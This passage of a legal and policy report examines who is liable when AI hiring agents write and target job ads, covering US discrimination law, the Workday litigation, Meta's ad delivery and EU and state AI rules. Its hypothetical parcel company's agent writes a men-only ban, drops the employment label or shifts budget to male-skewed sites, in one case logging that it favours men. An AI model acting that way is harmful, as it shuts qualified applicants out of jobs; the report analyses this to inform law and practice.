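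The federal government has also become more suspicious of targeted outreach. In 2006, the EEOC's manual on race discrimination told employers that they could attract more Black applicants by recruiting at schools with many Black students. In March 2025, the EEOC and the Justice Department said that an interest in diversity does not justify basing an employment decision even partly on race or sex. That July, the Justice Department warned organizations that receive federal money against choosing recruitment areas or institutions mainly for their racial or ethnic makeup. The July guidance isn't binding, but it discourages nearly the same practice that the EEOC had recommended. Employers with federal contracts or grants have the most reason to be careful.

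Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, since it already divides advertisers' money automatically between parts of a campaign and estimates users' race for VRS. That would solve the practical problem, because the employer would never handle the data. But it would sort people by sex and race more explicitly than VRS does, so it might be harder to defend under the government's current view.

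### Corrections open to everyone

The parcel company has other options that don't require it to sort people by sex or race. None has as much evidence behind it as budget splitting, and no study appears to have compared them on the same job ad.

The cheapest correction to try is a change in bidding. Corpus and Koenecke warn that the $2 cap on the price of a click in Google's grants to nonprofits looks neutral but can shut out whichever group costs more to reach. The parcel company's $2 bid has the same effect on Julia, who sees the driving job only if the company bids more than $4. Raising the bid above $4 for everyone would let her see the job without singling her out, though the company would pay more and reach fewer people. Choosing reach as the campaign's goal and running a few large campaigns instead of many tiny ones might also help, since both reduced skew in earlier tests on Facebook.

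Changing the ad's text or images has a less certain effect, since Ali and colleagues' lumber ads went mainly to white men no matter who was pictured. Plain pictures of the van and the route are probably safer because they don't suggest that the job is for one kind of person.

Since October 19, 2026, Meta has also let advertisers attach an age and sex to a creative, so an agent could aim a picture of a woman driver at women and a picture of a man at men. Even if both pictures reached equal numbers of people, the employer would be choosing what to show people based on their sex. An employer should switch this option off for job ads and check for it in any campaign an agent has built.

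Adding channels works on a larger scale. In the earlier example, guaranteeing the community page a share of the budget brought in more women, with a modest drop in applications. The company's reason for adding a channel should be to widen the search, as in "these four channels together reach most adults near the depot", because a reason like "this page is 65% women" describes a search for women. An agent usually records its reasons, and those records could become evidence, so the company should ask it to choose channels by how many local adults they add.

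Corpus and Koenecke recommend that public agencies consider outreach that doesn't depend on a platform's predictions. They cite a health-insurance program in Georgia that missed its enrollment targets after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads. Outside evaluators advised the state to work with public libraries and religious organizations instead. A parcel company could likewise post its listing on the state job bank, at driving schools and in libraries, where anyone can read it. The company won't get a breakdown of who reads a noticeboard, but it can ask applicants where they heard about the job and compare their answers with the voluntary forms on sex and race.

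## Who is liable for a discriminatory listing or campaign

Suppose the parcel company hires 19 drivers and only four are women. Julia, who never saw the ad, asks a lawyer whom she can sue. The possible defendants are the parcel company, the vendor that supplied its hiring agent, and Meta, which chose who saw the ad. The company will reply that nobody there picked the audience, the vendor will say it only sold software, and Meta will say it worked within the advertiser's settings.

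Julia can't sue the hiring agent itself, because American law treats a program as a tool of the people who use it. But the vendor that supplies the software can be an "agent" in the older legal sense, meaning a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control.

### The employer and the missing intent

An employer remains bound by Title VII whether a manager, a recruitment firm or a program does its hiring work. The Justice Department took that view when it settled with Elegant over an AI-written ad. Under Connecticut law, an employer's use of automated hiring technology has been no defense to a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to.

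Proving intent is harder for Julia, though she doesn't have to show hostility. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect children they might have. The Supreme Court held that a rule that sorts people by sex is disparate treatment even if the employer's motive is kind.

If the parcel company's agent limits the ad to men, Julia can make the same argument about that setting. The company gave the agent authority to choose an audience, so the agent's choice is the company's choice. The company can answer that somebody at Johnson Controls adopted the rule, whereas nobody at the depot knew about this setting. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI agent. Julia's argument looks stronger, because the Court in Johnson Controls examined what the rule did, not the motives behind it. Similarly,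 a company would not escape liability for a temporary clerk's "men only" ad by saying that its managers never read it.

The argument fails when the agent sorts people by something other than sex, such as postcodes or gaming sites, and Julia then needs evidence of purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that courts also use under Title VII, the Supreme Court said that purpose means acting "because of" the effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. An agent that moves money to gaming sites because they are cheap is acting "in spite of" that effect.

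*EEOC v. Consolidated Service Systems* (1993) would help the company. The Korean-born owner of a Chicago cleaning company had recruited by word of mouth, and about 81% of the people hired were Korean, in a county where Koreans were less than 1% of the workforce. The federal appeals court in Chicago found no intentional discrimination, because word of mouth was the cheapest way to recruit and the owner had done nothing else to favor Koreans.

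Sometimes the discriminatory motive comes from a person who instructs the agent. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about an army reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for a dismissal that biased supervisors set in motion, even if a different manager makes the final decision. If a depot manager tells the agent that "the guys" work out best and the agent then targets the ad at men, Julia could argue that the manager's bias caused the targeting, but she would need the prompt to prove it.

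Proof of intent also affects how much a plaintiff can recover. Title VII allows distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. The cap on those damages runs from $50,000 for the smallest employers to $300,000 for those with more than 500 workers. Without proof of intent, Julia could get a court order and perhaps lost wages, and few lawyers would take a case over one driving job for so little.

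### Claims that need no motive

Section 704(b) of Title VII bans discriminatory job notices regardless of intent. If a listing says "young men wanted", it doesn't matter whether a manager, a model or an old template supplied the phrase.

It is less clear whether an audience setting can break the same rule. The EEOC thought it could in 2019, when it found that employers had broken the law by limiting who could see their Facebook ads. *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022) sets out the argument for that reading. In the 1970s, the Justice Department sued a housing company for placing ads in newspapers with mostly Black or mostly white readers. A federal housing regulation now treats it as an unlawful preference to choose media in a way that denies people information because of race or sex.

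The counterargument rests on the statute's word "indicates". A notice indicates a preference to its readers, and readers of the parcel company's ad can't see the audience settings. The regulation on choosing media covers housing, and the EEOC has no equally broad rule for jobs. The EEOC's findings of reasonable cause also don't bind courts. An employer should still assume that a men-only audience is unlawful, because choosing one is also disparate treatment.

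Disparate impact is the other route to liability that doesn't require proof of motive, and it fits an agent that only seeks low costs. Julia would have to name a specific practice and show that it caused the gap between men and women before a court considered business necessity or less harmful alternatives. She might have difficulty showing that choosing where to advertise counts as a practice. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1991), the appeals court in Chicago held that an employer which merely let its workers tell their friends about jobs had not done enough to cause a disparity. The parcel company would have trouble relying on that decision, because buying ads and moving the budget is a more active choice.

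### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC had already withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring that January. In September it told staff in an internal memo to close nearly all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the workers would get letters by October 31 giving them 90 days to sue. Paretti, in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, thought it reasonably certain that the agency would not bring disparate-impact lawsuits itself.

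A former Amazon delivery driver sued to stop the closures after the EEOC dropped its investigation of her complaint. She had alleged that Amazon denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. A federal judge dismissed her case in November 2025 because she lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue, according to HR Dive (2025).

None of this changed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it, so applicants can still sue. But they have lost the help that mattered most in advertising cases, which was the EEOC's power to demand records of who saw an ad. Applicants can't see that themselves. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency has also eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists. A later administration would have to hire new ones before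 it could resume this work.

New York and New Jersey, by contrast, have recently adopted their own disparate-impact rules, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. An employer that advertises in several states therefore can't rely on the federal retreat from disparate impact to protect it from liability.

### Age claims by people who never got the job

Older applicants face an extra obstacle under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Its ban on classifying people by age mentions only employees, while Title VII's matching ban on classifying people by sex or race covers "employees or applicants". Two federal appeals courts have concluded that outside applicants can't use the age clause to bring a disparate-impact claim.

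In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the tobacco company had given a recruitment contractor guidelines for sales jobs, describing the ideal candidate as two or three years out of college and telling the contractor to stay away from people with eight to ten years in sales. A 49-year-old whom the contractor had screened out sued, and the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled against his disparate-impact claim. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. The appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin also ruled for the employer.

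A hiring agent could easily produce either rule from a brief that asks for someone "early in their career". In those six states, an older applicant couldn't bring a federal disparate-impact claim against the employer, but could still bring a claim of disparate treatment or a claim under state law. Elsewhere, it is unsettled whether applicants can bring federal disparate-impact claims. On March 6, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco held that they can, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a higher court could reverse it.

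The one large lawsuit over age limits in Facebook job ads, *Bradley v. T-Mobile*, failed at an early stage. The Communications Workers of America and several older workers sued T-Mobile, Amazon and others in 2017. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in March 2020, mainly over standing. The workers had to show that the hidden ads had injured them personally, not only that the companies had hidden job ads from people their age.

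Anyone who sues over an ad they never saw will probably have trouble establishing standing. Julia's best evidence would be proof that she met the requirements and a record that she was looking for driving work in the same weeks, such as applications to other companies.

### The vendor as the employer's legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on vendor liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of his applications were rejected, some within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

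Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Lin ruled that Workday could be such an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the traditional work of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. She contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet, whose maker has no part in the decision when an employer uses it to sort workers by birth date and drop everyone over 40.

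Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this theory against the objection that the employer doesn't control the vendor. In common law, an agent acts on behalf of another party and subject to that party's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it, and that employers have this right because they can switch off a feature, override a result or end the contract.

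Workday also argued that parts of the case depended on courts deferring to the EEOC, which the Supreme Court stopped requiring in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Chang replies that the agent theory comes from the statute's text and the common law, so the EEOC's change of position can't undo it.

The case has grown, but the main question is still unsettled. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

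On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include it, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. Nobody has yet proved in court that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

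The theory could fairly easily extend to job advertising, because writing a listing and deciding where to run it are also traditional employer functions. California's civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025, define an agent as someone who exercises such a function for an employer, including through an automated system, and give applicant recruitment as an example. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin refused to strike the plaintiffs' allegations about recruitment, although the ruling was only procedural.

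A vendor that runs ads may also face a claim that it is an "employment agency", a separate category under Title VII. Judge Lin rejected that argument against Workday because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). A company whose software finds applicants for employers is much closer to that description, and the ban on discriminatory notices applies directly to employment agencies.

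Liability would depend heavily on how much the software decides. Chang treats a product that only stores data as a tool and one that rejects people on its own as a legal agent. If a product makes recommendations, the test is whether recruiters really consider them or approve them automatically. By that test, adkit would usually be a tool, because it holds each change until the user approves it. A service that moves the parcel company's budget overnight would be a legal agent. A publisher of open model weights would not be liable, because the employer that runs the model has not hired anyone to act for it.

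Liability is harder to assign for general-purpose assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chang cites a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025, in which a journalist had chosen the prompt and soon recognized that the answer was false. A manager who asks a chatbot for a draft and reads it is in a similar position to the journalist. A manager who connects the same chatbot to an ad account and leaves it unsupervised has delegated the decision, but the chatbot's maker never offered to recruit anyone. Courts have not yet ruled on that arrangement.

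Plaintiffs are also suing under consumer-reporting law. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, applicants allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge. This approach suits screening better than advertising, because an ad campaign rarely produces a report on a named person.

### The platform

Newspapers once sorted job ads by sex, and the *Pittsburgh Press* let employers choose between columns headed "Jobs—Male Interest" and "Jobs—Female Interest". The city ordered the newspaper to stop, and it claimed First Amendment protection. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the First Amendment didn't protect this kind of sorting, because sex discrimination in hiring was illegal and the columns helped employers practice it. The case concerned a city ordinance, so the decision doesn't make publishers liable under Title VII.

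A platform would have to count as an employment agency to be liable under federal law. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi cite a 1972 ruling in Mississippi that a newspaper can be one if it actively helps classify ads by sex, and the EEOC's later view that a newspaper that doesn't classify them is not one. They argue that Facebook's delivery software does the classifying. Unlike a woman in 1965, who could read the men's column, a woman who isn't shown an ad on Facebook doesn't know it exists.

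Online platforms have a defense that newspapers lacked. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had kept life-insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. A California appeals court let her case go ahead in 2023, holding that Section 230 did not protect Facebook at that stage because the company had built the targeting tools and delivery software she blamed and was not just passing on other people's ads.

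*Liapes* binds trial courts in California, but it concerned insurance and a state civil rights law, and the court decided only that the complaint could proceed. Federal judges may read Section 230 differently. Section 230 is also a weaker defense for the vendor of a hiring agent that writes the ad, since the vendor's own software produced the words.

Real Women in Trucking, a nonprofit for women drivers, made the most direct challenge to how job ads are delivered when it filed a charge with the EEOC in December 2022. The group's lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, collected more than 75 job ads from Facebook's public Ad Library.

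| Ad | Men | Women | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers, Raleigh–Durham | 94% | 5% | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | over 99% | under 1% | 9% |
| Food and hospitality jobs at a health care facility | 17% | 83% | 13% |

The employers had opened all three ads to every adult. Among Facebook users interested in job hunting, 54% were women and 28% were 55 or older.

These ads came from real employers, unlike those in the academic audits. But the 75 ads aren't a random sample, because the Ad Library published viewers' age and sex only for ads that Facebook had classed as political, sometimes by mistake. The lawyers also had no paired ads to rule out other causes. Meta could reply that fewer than one truck driver in ten is a woman, though current drivers are a poor baseline.

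Meta said it was reviewing the complaint and called fairness in ads "an industrywide challenge", according to Claims Journal. The charge was still pending when lawyers from AARP Foundation (2023), which represents older people, joined it in December 2023. No outcome appears to be public, but the law requires the EEOC to keep charges confidential, so there may still have been one. The memo of September 2025 shouldn't have ended the case automatically, because the truckers allege disparate treatment, claiming that the software uses each person's age and sex. Since the filing, Meta has extended its Variance Reduction System to job ads, so a ruling now might concern a system that no longer works the same way.

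### The European rulings

European regulators have gone further than American ones, though they can't force Meta to change. Their rulings rest on experiments by Global Witness. In 2021 it bought ads in the UK that linked to real vacancies, and its only targeting instruction to Facebook was to show them to adults there. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Global Witness repeated the experiment in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported results in which 79% of the people who saw ads for pre-school jobs were women.

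Global Witness did not pair employers as Imana and colleagues did, so its figures alone can't separate the software's choices from differences in who clicks. Meta had the data that could have separated them. The figures were enough in Europe because, under EU equality law, a complainant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side, which must then show that there was none.

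On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. The complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira explain the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*. The Institute treated showing job ads as a service, so it didn't need to decide whether Meta was an employer or an employment agency. It found that Meta had not rebutted the presumption of discrimination, and that Meta had a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and counteract any it found. The Institute had taken a similar line in 2023 with the dating app Breeze, which suspected its own algorithm of disadvantaging dark-skinned users. It decided that Breeze had to prevent this, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and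 the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

The Institute's rulings aren't binding, and it can't fine Meta or order it to make changes. But Dutch courts take the rulings seriously and normally give reasons when they disagree, so the ruling would help a plaintiff.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025, after complaints by Global Witness and two women's groups. It recommended that Meta fix the problem within three months. Meta disagreed and said it was "assessing its options", according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. This decision is also a recommendation. The authority can publicize a refusal and submit its views to a court, but it can't impose a penalty. The deadline has long passed, and neither Meta nor the authority seems to have announced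 the outcome. Global Witness also took its evidence to the UK's equality and data-protection regulators, but neither appears to have ruled.

Neither ruling was against an employer. An employer in Europe would have less room than an American one to argue that it meant no harm, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that liability for sex discrimination in hiring doesn't depend on fault.

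### Three versions of the driver campaign

The parcel company's liability depends on what its agent did. In the first row below, the agent limited the job to men in both the listing and the audience. In the next row, it left out Meta's employment label but opened the ad to everyone, and 80% of the viewers were men. In the last row, it avoided both mistakes but then moved $1,800 of the $2,000 to the sports and gaming sites.

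| The agent's act | Best claim against the company | Vendor | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a ban | Unlawful notice, disparate treatment | Probably a legal agent if nobody approved the ad | Exposed for the audience, less so for the text |
| Omitted the category | Disparate impact | Possibly a legal agent | The main target, since its software caused the skew |
| Chased low cost | Disparate impact | Probably a legal agent if it controlled the budget | Little exposure for a choice made elsewhere |

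If an agent posts a listing that explicitly bars a protected group, the company would almost certainly lose a discrimination case. The listing violates the notice rule as soon as it appears, and no one has to show why the agent wrote it. Quick removal and a record of checks might reduce the penalty but wouldn't erase the violation.

Omitting the category breaks Meta's rules, but no federal discrimination law requires an employer to use the label. The omission still matters as evidence. Julia could point out that a one-word change would have switched on Meta's correction, which is the sort of alternative that is relevant to a disparate impact claim. The company could answer that Title VII requires an employer to have *refused* an alternative, and that it can't refuse something it didn't know about. That answer no longer works once someone reads the error log. It is also uncertain how much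 the label would have helped.

In the low-cost version, Julia's case relies on statistics. An even split of the budget would have made women 39% of the agent's 194 applicants, or 75, but only 45 were women. That shortfall is about 4.4 standard deviations, and courts become suspicious beyond two or three. Among the 19 people hired, the shortfall is three women, or 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Julia's claim would therefore be stronger if she based it on the applicants rather than the hires.

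The company's best defense is the price, but a guaranteed minimum for the community page would have meant only one or two fewer hires. It would be hard to call avoiding that loss a business necessity, and in Europe cost alone can't justify indirect discrimination.

The agent's own log could turn this into a case of intentional discrimination. An entry such as "Moved budget to channel A, lower cost per application" gives a reason unrelated to sex, while "Women cost more to reach, so favor male audiences" shows that the agent chose the audience by sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that women's longer average lifespan did not allow an employer to make them pay more into a pension fund than men, even though their pensions did cost more.

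### Proposals for dividing the liability

Chang would make vendors directly liable to applicants when their software significantly influences the decision, and let vendors and employers divide the cost by contract. Workday already negotiates such terms with its customers. Chang answers the objection that this would cripple the software industry by pointing out that staffing agencies and recruiters have carried the same liability for decades.

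The test is the weak point because a vendor's liability would depend on how carefully each customer reads the agent's proposals, which the vendor can't control and may not know. Contracts also protect large buyers better than small ones. A parcel company with one depot will probably accept the vendor's standard terms, which usually limit what the vendor will pay.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of conduct, or presume an intention from what the system did. Otherwise, people could gain an advantage by delegating to software. For the parcel company, this would mean treating a men-only audience as if a manager had chosen it. Critics can fairly object that presuming intent would expose an employer to punitive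 damages for a software error. The idea is easier to defend for explicit exclusions, where a human's motive would hardly matter anyway, than for cases where the budget drifts towards cheap clicks.

In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim reads Title VII more broadly, arguing that its ban on classifying people in ways that deprive them of opportunities already covers biased algorithms, whatever anyone intended. This reading would need no new law, and it fits ad delivery well, since deciding who sees an ad is a way of classifying people. But judges would have to widen a theory close to disparate impact, which the federal government wants to abolish.

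Another possibility is to hold the employer responsible for everything its agent does, and let it recover damages from the vendor if the software caused the discrimination. This is the simplest rule for applicants, who know which company was hiring but often can't find out whose software it used. It is hard on a small employer that bought a product advertised as fair. It also doesn't address skew that arises inside Meta's ad system, where the employer can't see the predictions and may have paid for a balanced audience.

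The Dutch Institute's approach deals with that last problem by giving the company that holds the data a duty to monitor. The drawback is that platforms would have to estimate the sex or race of the people who see job ads. Meta already does this for its own correction. Smaller job boards don't, and might prefer to stop personalizing job ads.

Making both the employer and the vendor of a hiring agent liable to the applicant seems best. The employer sets the agent's goal and owns the ad account, while the vendor knows how the agent responds to that goal, so each can prevent mistakes the other can't. The rulings in *Mobley* so far move in that direction, but they are preliminary and come from one district judge.

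## Rules on using AI to recruit

Discrimination law mostly applies once someone has been harmed. Newer rules require employers and software vendors to take steps before and during recruitment with AI, such as keeping records, warning applicants or having a person check the results. Several of these rules cover only the screening of applicants, not job advertising.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its first example under recruitment is placing "targeted job advertisements", followed by filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

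The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the reason that targeting determines who learns of a vacancy. The draft always treats a system that places job ads by profiling as high-risk. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to predict things about people, such as their interests. One example is a social media system that uses an advertiser's criteria, such as age or sector, to pick the audience. Meta delivers ads in a similar way, so the act probably covers its software as well as the parcel company's agent.

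The category excludes ads that present the company as a good employer but aren't tied to a vacancy. It also excludes contextual ads, which are placed according to a site's content rather than who is visiting it.

The driver campaign seems to fall under the contextual exception, because anyone who visited the sports and gaming sites could see the ad after the agent moved the budget there. But the move raised men's share of applicants from 61% to 77%, and the draft guidelines also treat a system that does no profiling as high-risk if it can lead to discrimination. The company and a regulator could therefore each cite the draft in their favor. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means (DLA Piper, 2026).

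Writing the listing can also be high-risk. Under the draft, a tool is exempt if it turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description, but high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. The parcel company's agent does this whenever the manager names none. Software that only flags discriminatory wording, using terms that human experts have reviewed, is not high-risk. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

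The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

| | Provider (such as the agent's vendor) | Deployer (such as the parcel company) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, examine data for bias, test the system, write the technical documentation, register the system | Appoint trained people to oversee it, and tell workers' representatives if it will be used on staff |
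| During use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, check that the data it enters is relevant, and suspend use if a serious risk appears |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| People affected | Supply clear instructions to deployers | Tell people when the system helps make decisions about them |

Providers of recruitment systems check their own compliance, with no outside auditor. Public employers must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most breaches of the high-risk rules carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

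These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent might soon lose that exemption if its vendor swaps in a new model every few months.

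Stan reports that the act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. They mainly cover chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines, and deepfakes. The text of an ordinary job ad needs no label, but a realistic AI-generated picture of a driver might need one.

According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a US or UK company that uses an AI tool to assess candidates in the EU may be directly subject to the EU AI Act, and the act covers freelancers as well as employees. Many parcel drivers in Europe are self-employed, so a campaign to recruit them would also be covered.

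### Ads based on sensitive data in the EU

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The ban has applied to the largest platforms, such as Facebook and LinkedIn, since late August 2023 and to others since February 17, 2024. It does not apply to small platforms or to employers.

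Sex and age aren't on the list of sensitive data, so the ban doesn't stop a driver ad from going mostly to men, or employers from setting age limits as they used to on Facebook. It may do more about race discrimination, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In June 2024, after the Commission asked about this, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they belong to, which can hint at ethnicity or politics.

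The largest platforms must also keep a public archive of all their ads, including the main targeting settings and the number of people reached. A jobseeker's lawyer could use it to find a driver job ad targeted only at men. The archive does not have to include the sex of the people who saw an ad, so skewed delivery can remain hidden.

To measure skew by ethnicity, an employer needs data that EU privacy law restricts. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for some processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

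### California and Illinois

California has the clearest American rules on AI and job ads. They took effect on October 1, 2025, and apply to employers with at least five workers and to companies that recruit on their behalf. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) lists "directing job advertisements or other recruiting materials to targeted groups" as a task such systems can perform. The council's announcement, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), gives the example of ad software that shows cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers, the pattern Ali and colleagues found on Facebook.

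The regulations forbid recruiting that excludes or classifies people by a protected characteristic, and advertising methods *intended* to discriminate. An agent that allocates ad spending only by price might not meet that test of intent. But another section bans any automated system that discriminates, and a third bans neutral practices that hurt one group without a business need. The regulations don't specify which of these rules applies to an ad budget skewed toward one group.

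The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. If a company finds that 65% of the people who viewed its ad for drivers are men and does nothing, it has created evidence against itself, but it can't avoid this risk by not testing, because a lack of testing is also relevant.

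Employers must keep the system's data for four years. For the driver campaign, that would probably include the brief, the targeting settings, the agent's log and the viewer breakdowns it received from Meta. According to Littler's *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, the council dropped an earlier draft's requirement that anyone selling such a system also keep the data, along with a proposal to make vendors that only supply tools liable for aiding discrimination.

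The rules also define an "applicant" to include anyone who can prove that a discriminatory practice deterred them from applying. This might help Julia if a court accepts that hiding a job from someone deters them. Employers may also try to attract people from underrepresented groups, which supports adding channels that reach more women. It is less clear whether this permission covers separate budgets for men and women, because separate budgets also classify people by sex.

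Illinois, like California, bans discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. Since January 1, 2026, its law HB 3773 has barred employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating in recruitment and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, according to Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024). If the parcel company's agent drops the mostly Black postcodes because applications from them cost more, the company could say that it used them as a guide to price, not race, but the ban on discriminatory effects would still apply.

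Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The state human rights department's *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) set out the details and covered employers with even one worker. The draft required notice when AI directs certain job ads to targeted groups or areas, but not when it only designs a posting. It also required employers to keep records of the notices and their AI use for three years.

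The department temporarily withdrew the draft in June 2026, but the statute's duties remain in force, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The statute requires notice to "an employee", and the draft extended this to prospective employees. The parcel company would be safest disclosing its use of AI in the listing and on its website. Julia would miss both notices because she doesn't see the ad and has no reason to visit the site.

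### Colorado and New York City

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in 2024, requiring companies that use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the system's impact. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it on May 14, before it took effect, with a narrower law due to start on January 1, 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) governs automated systems that materially influence a "consequential decision" about a person, including decisions on access to a job. The definition excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation", and the text does not distinguish job ads from product ads. A lawyer for Julia could argue that the exclusion was meant for selling products, since an ad that hides a vacancy affects access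 to a job, but the employer would probably win.

The law covers screening, so if the parcel company's agent helps reject applicants, the company must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the system's part in the decision. The applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The company must keep records for three years. The attorney general enforces the law, and applicants can't sue under it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a company might avoid these duties if a person independently reviews every output along with the information behind it.

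California's privacy regulations, which are separate from its civil rights rules, also exclude advertising from their requirements for automated decisions. Those requirements start on January 1, 2027.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 5, 2023, doesn't cover advertising either. It applies to tools that score or rank people and substantially assist a decision about hiring or promotion. The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so software that finds people or shows them ads isn't covered. An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

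The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the parcel company's ad reaches mostly men, and the agent then advances male and female applicants at equal rates, the company still passes. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one violation among 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

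### Federal pressure on state rules

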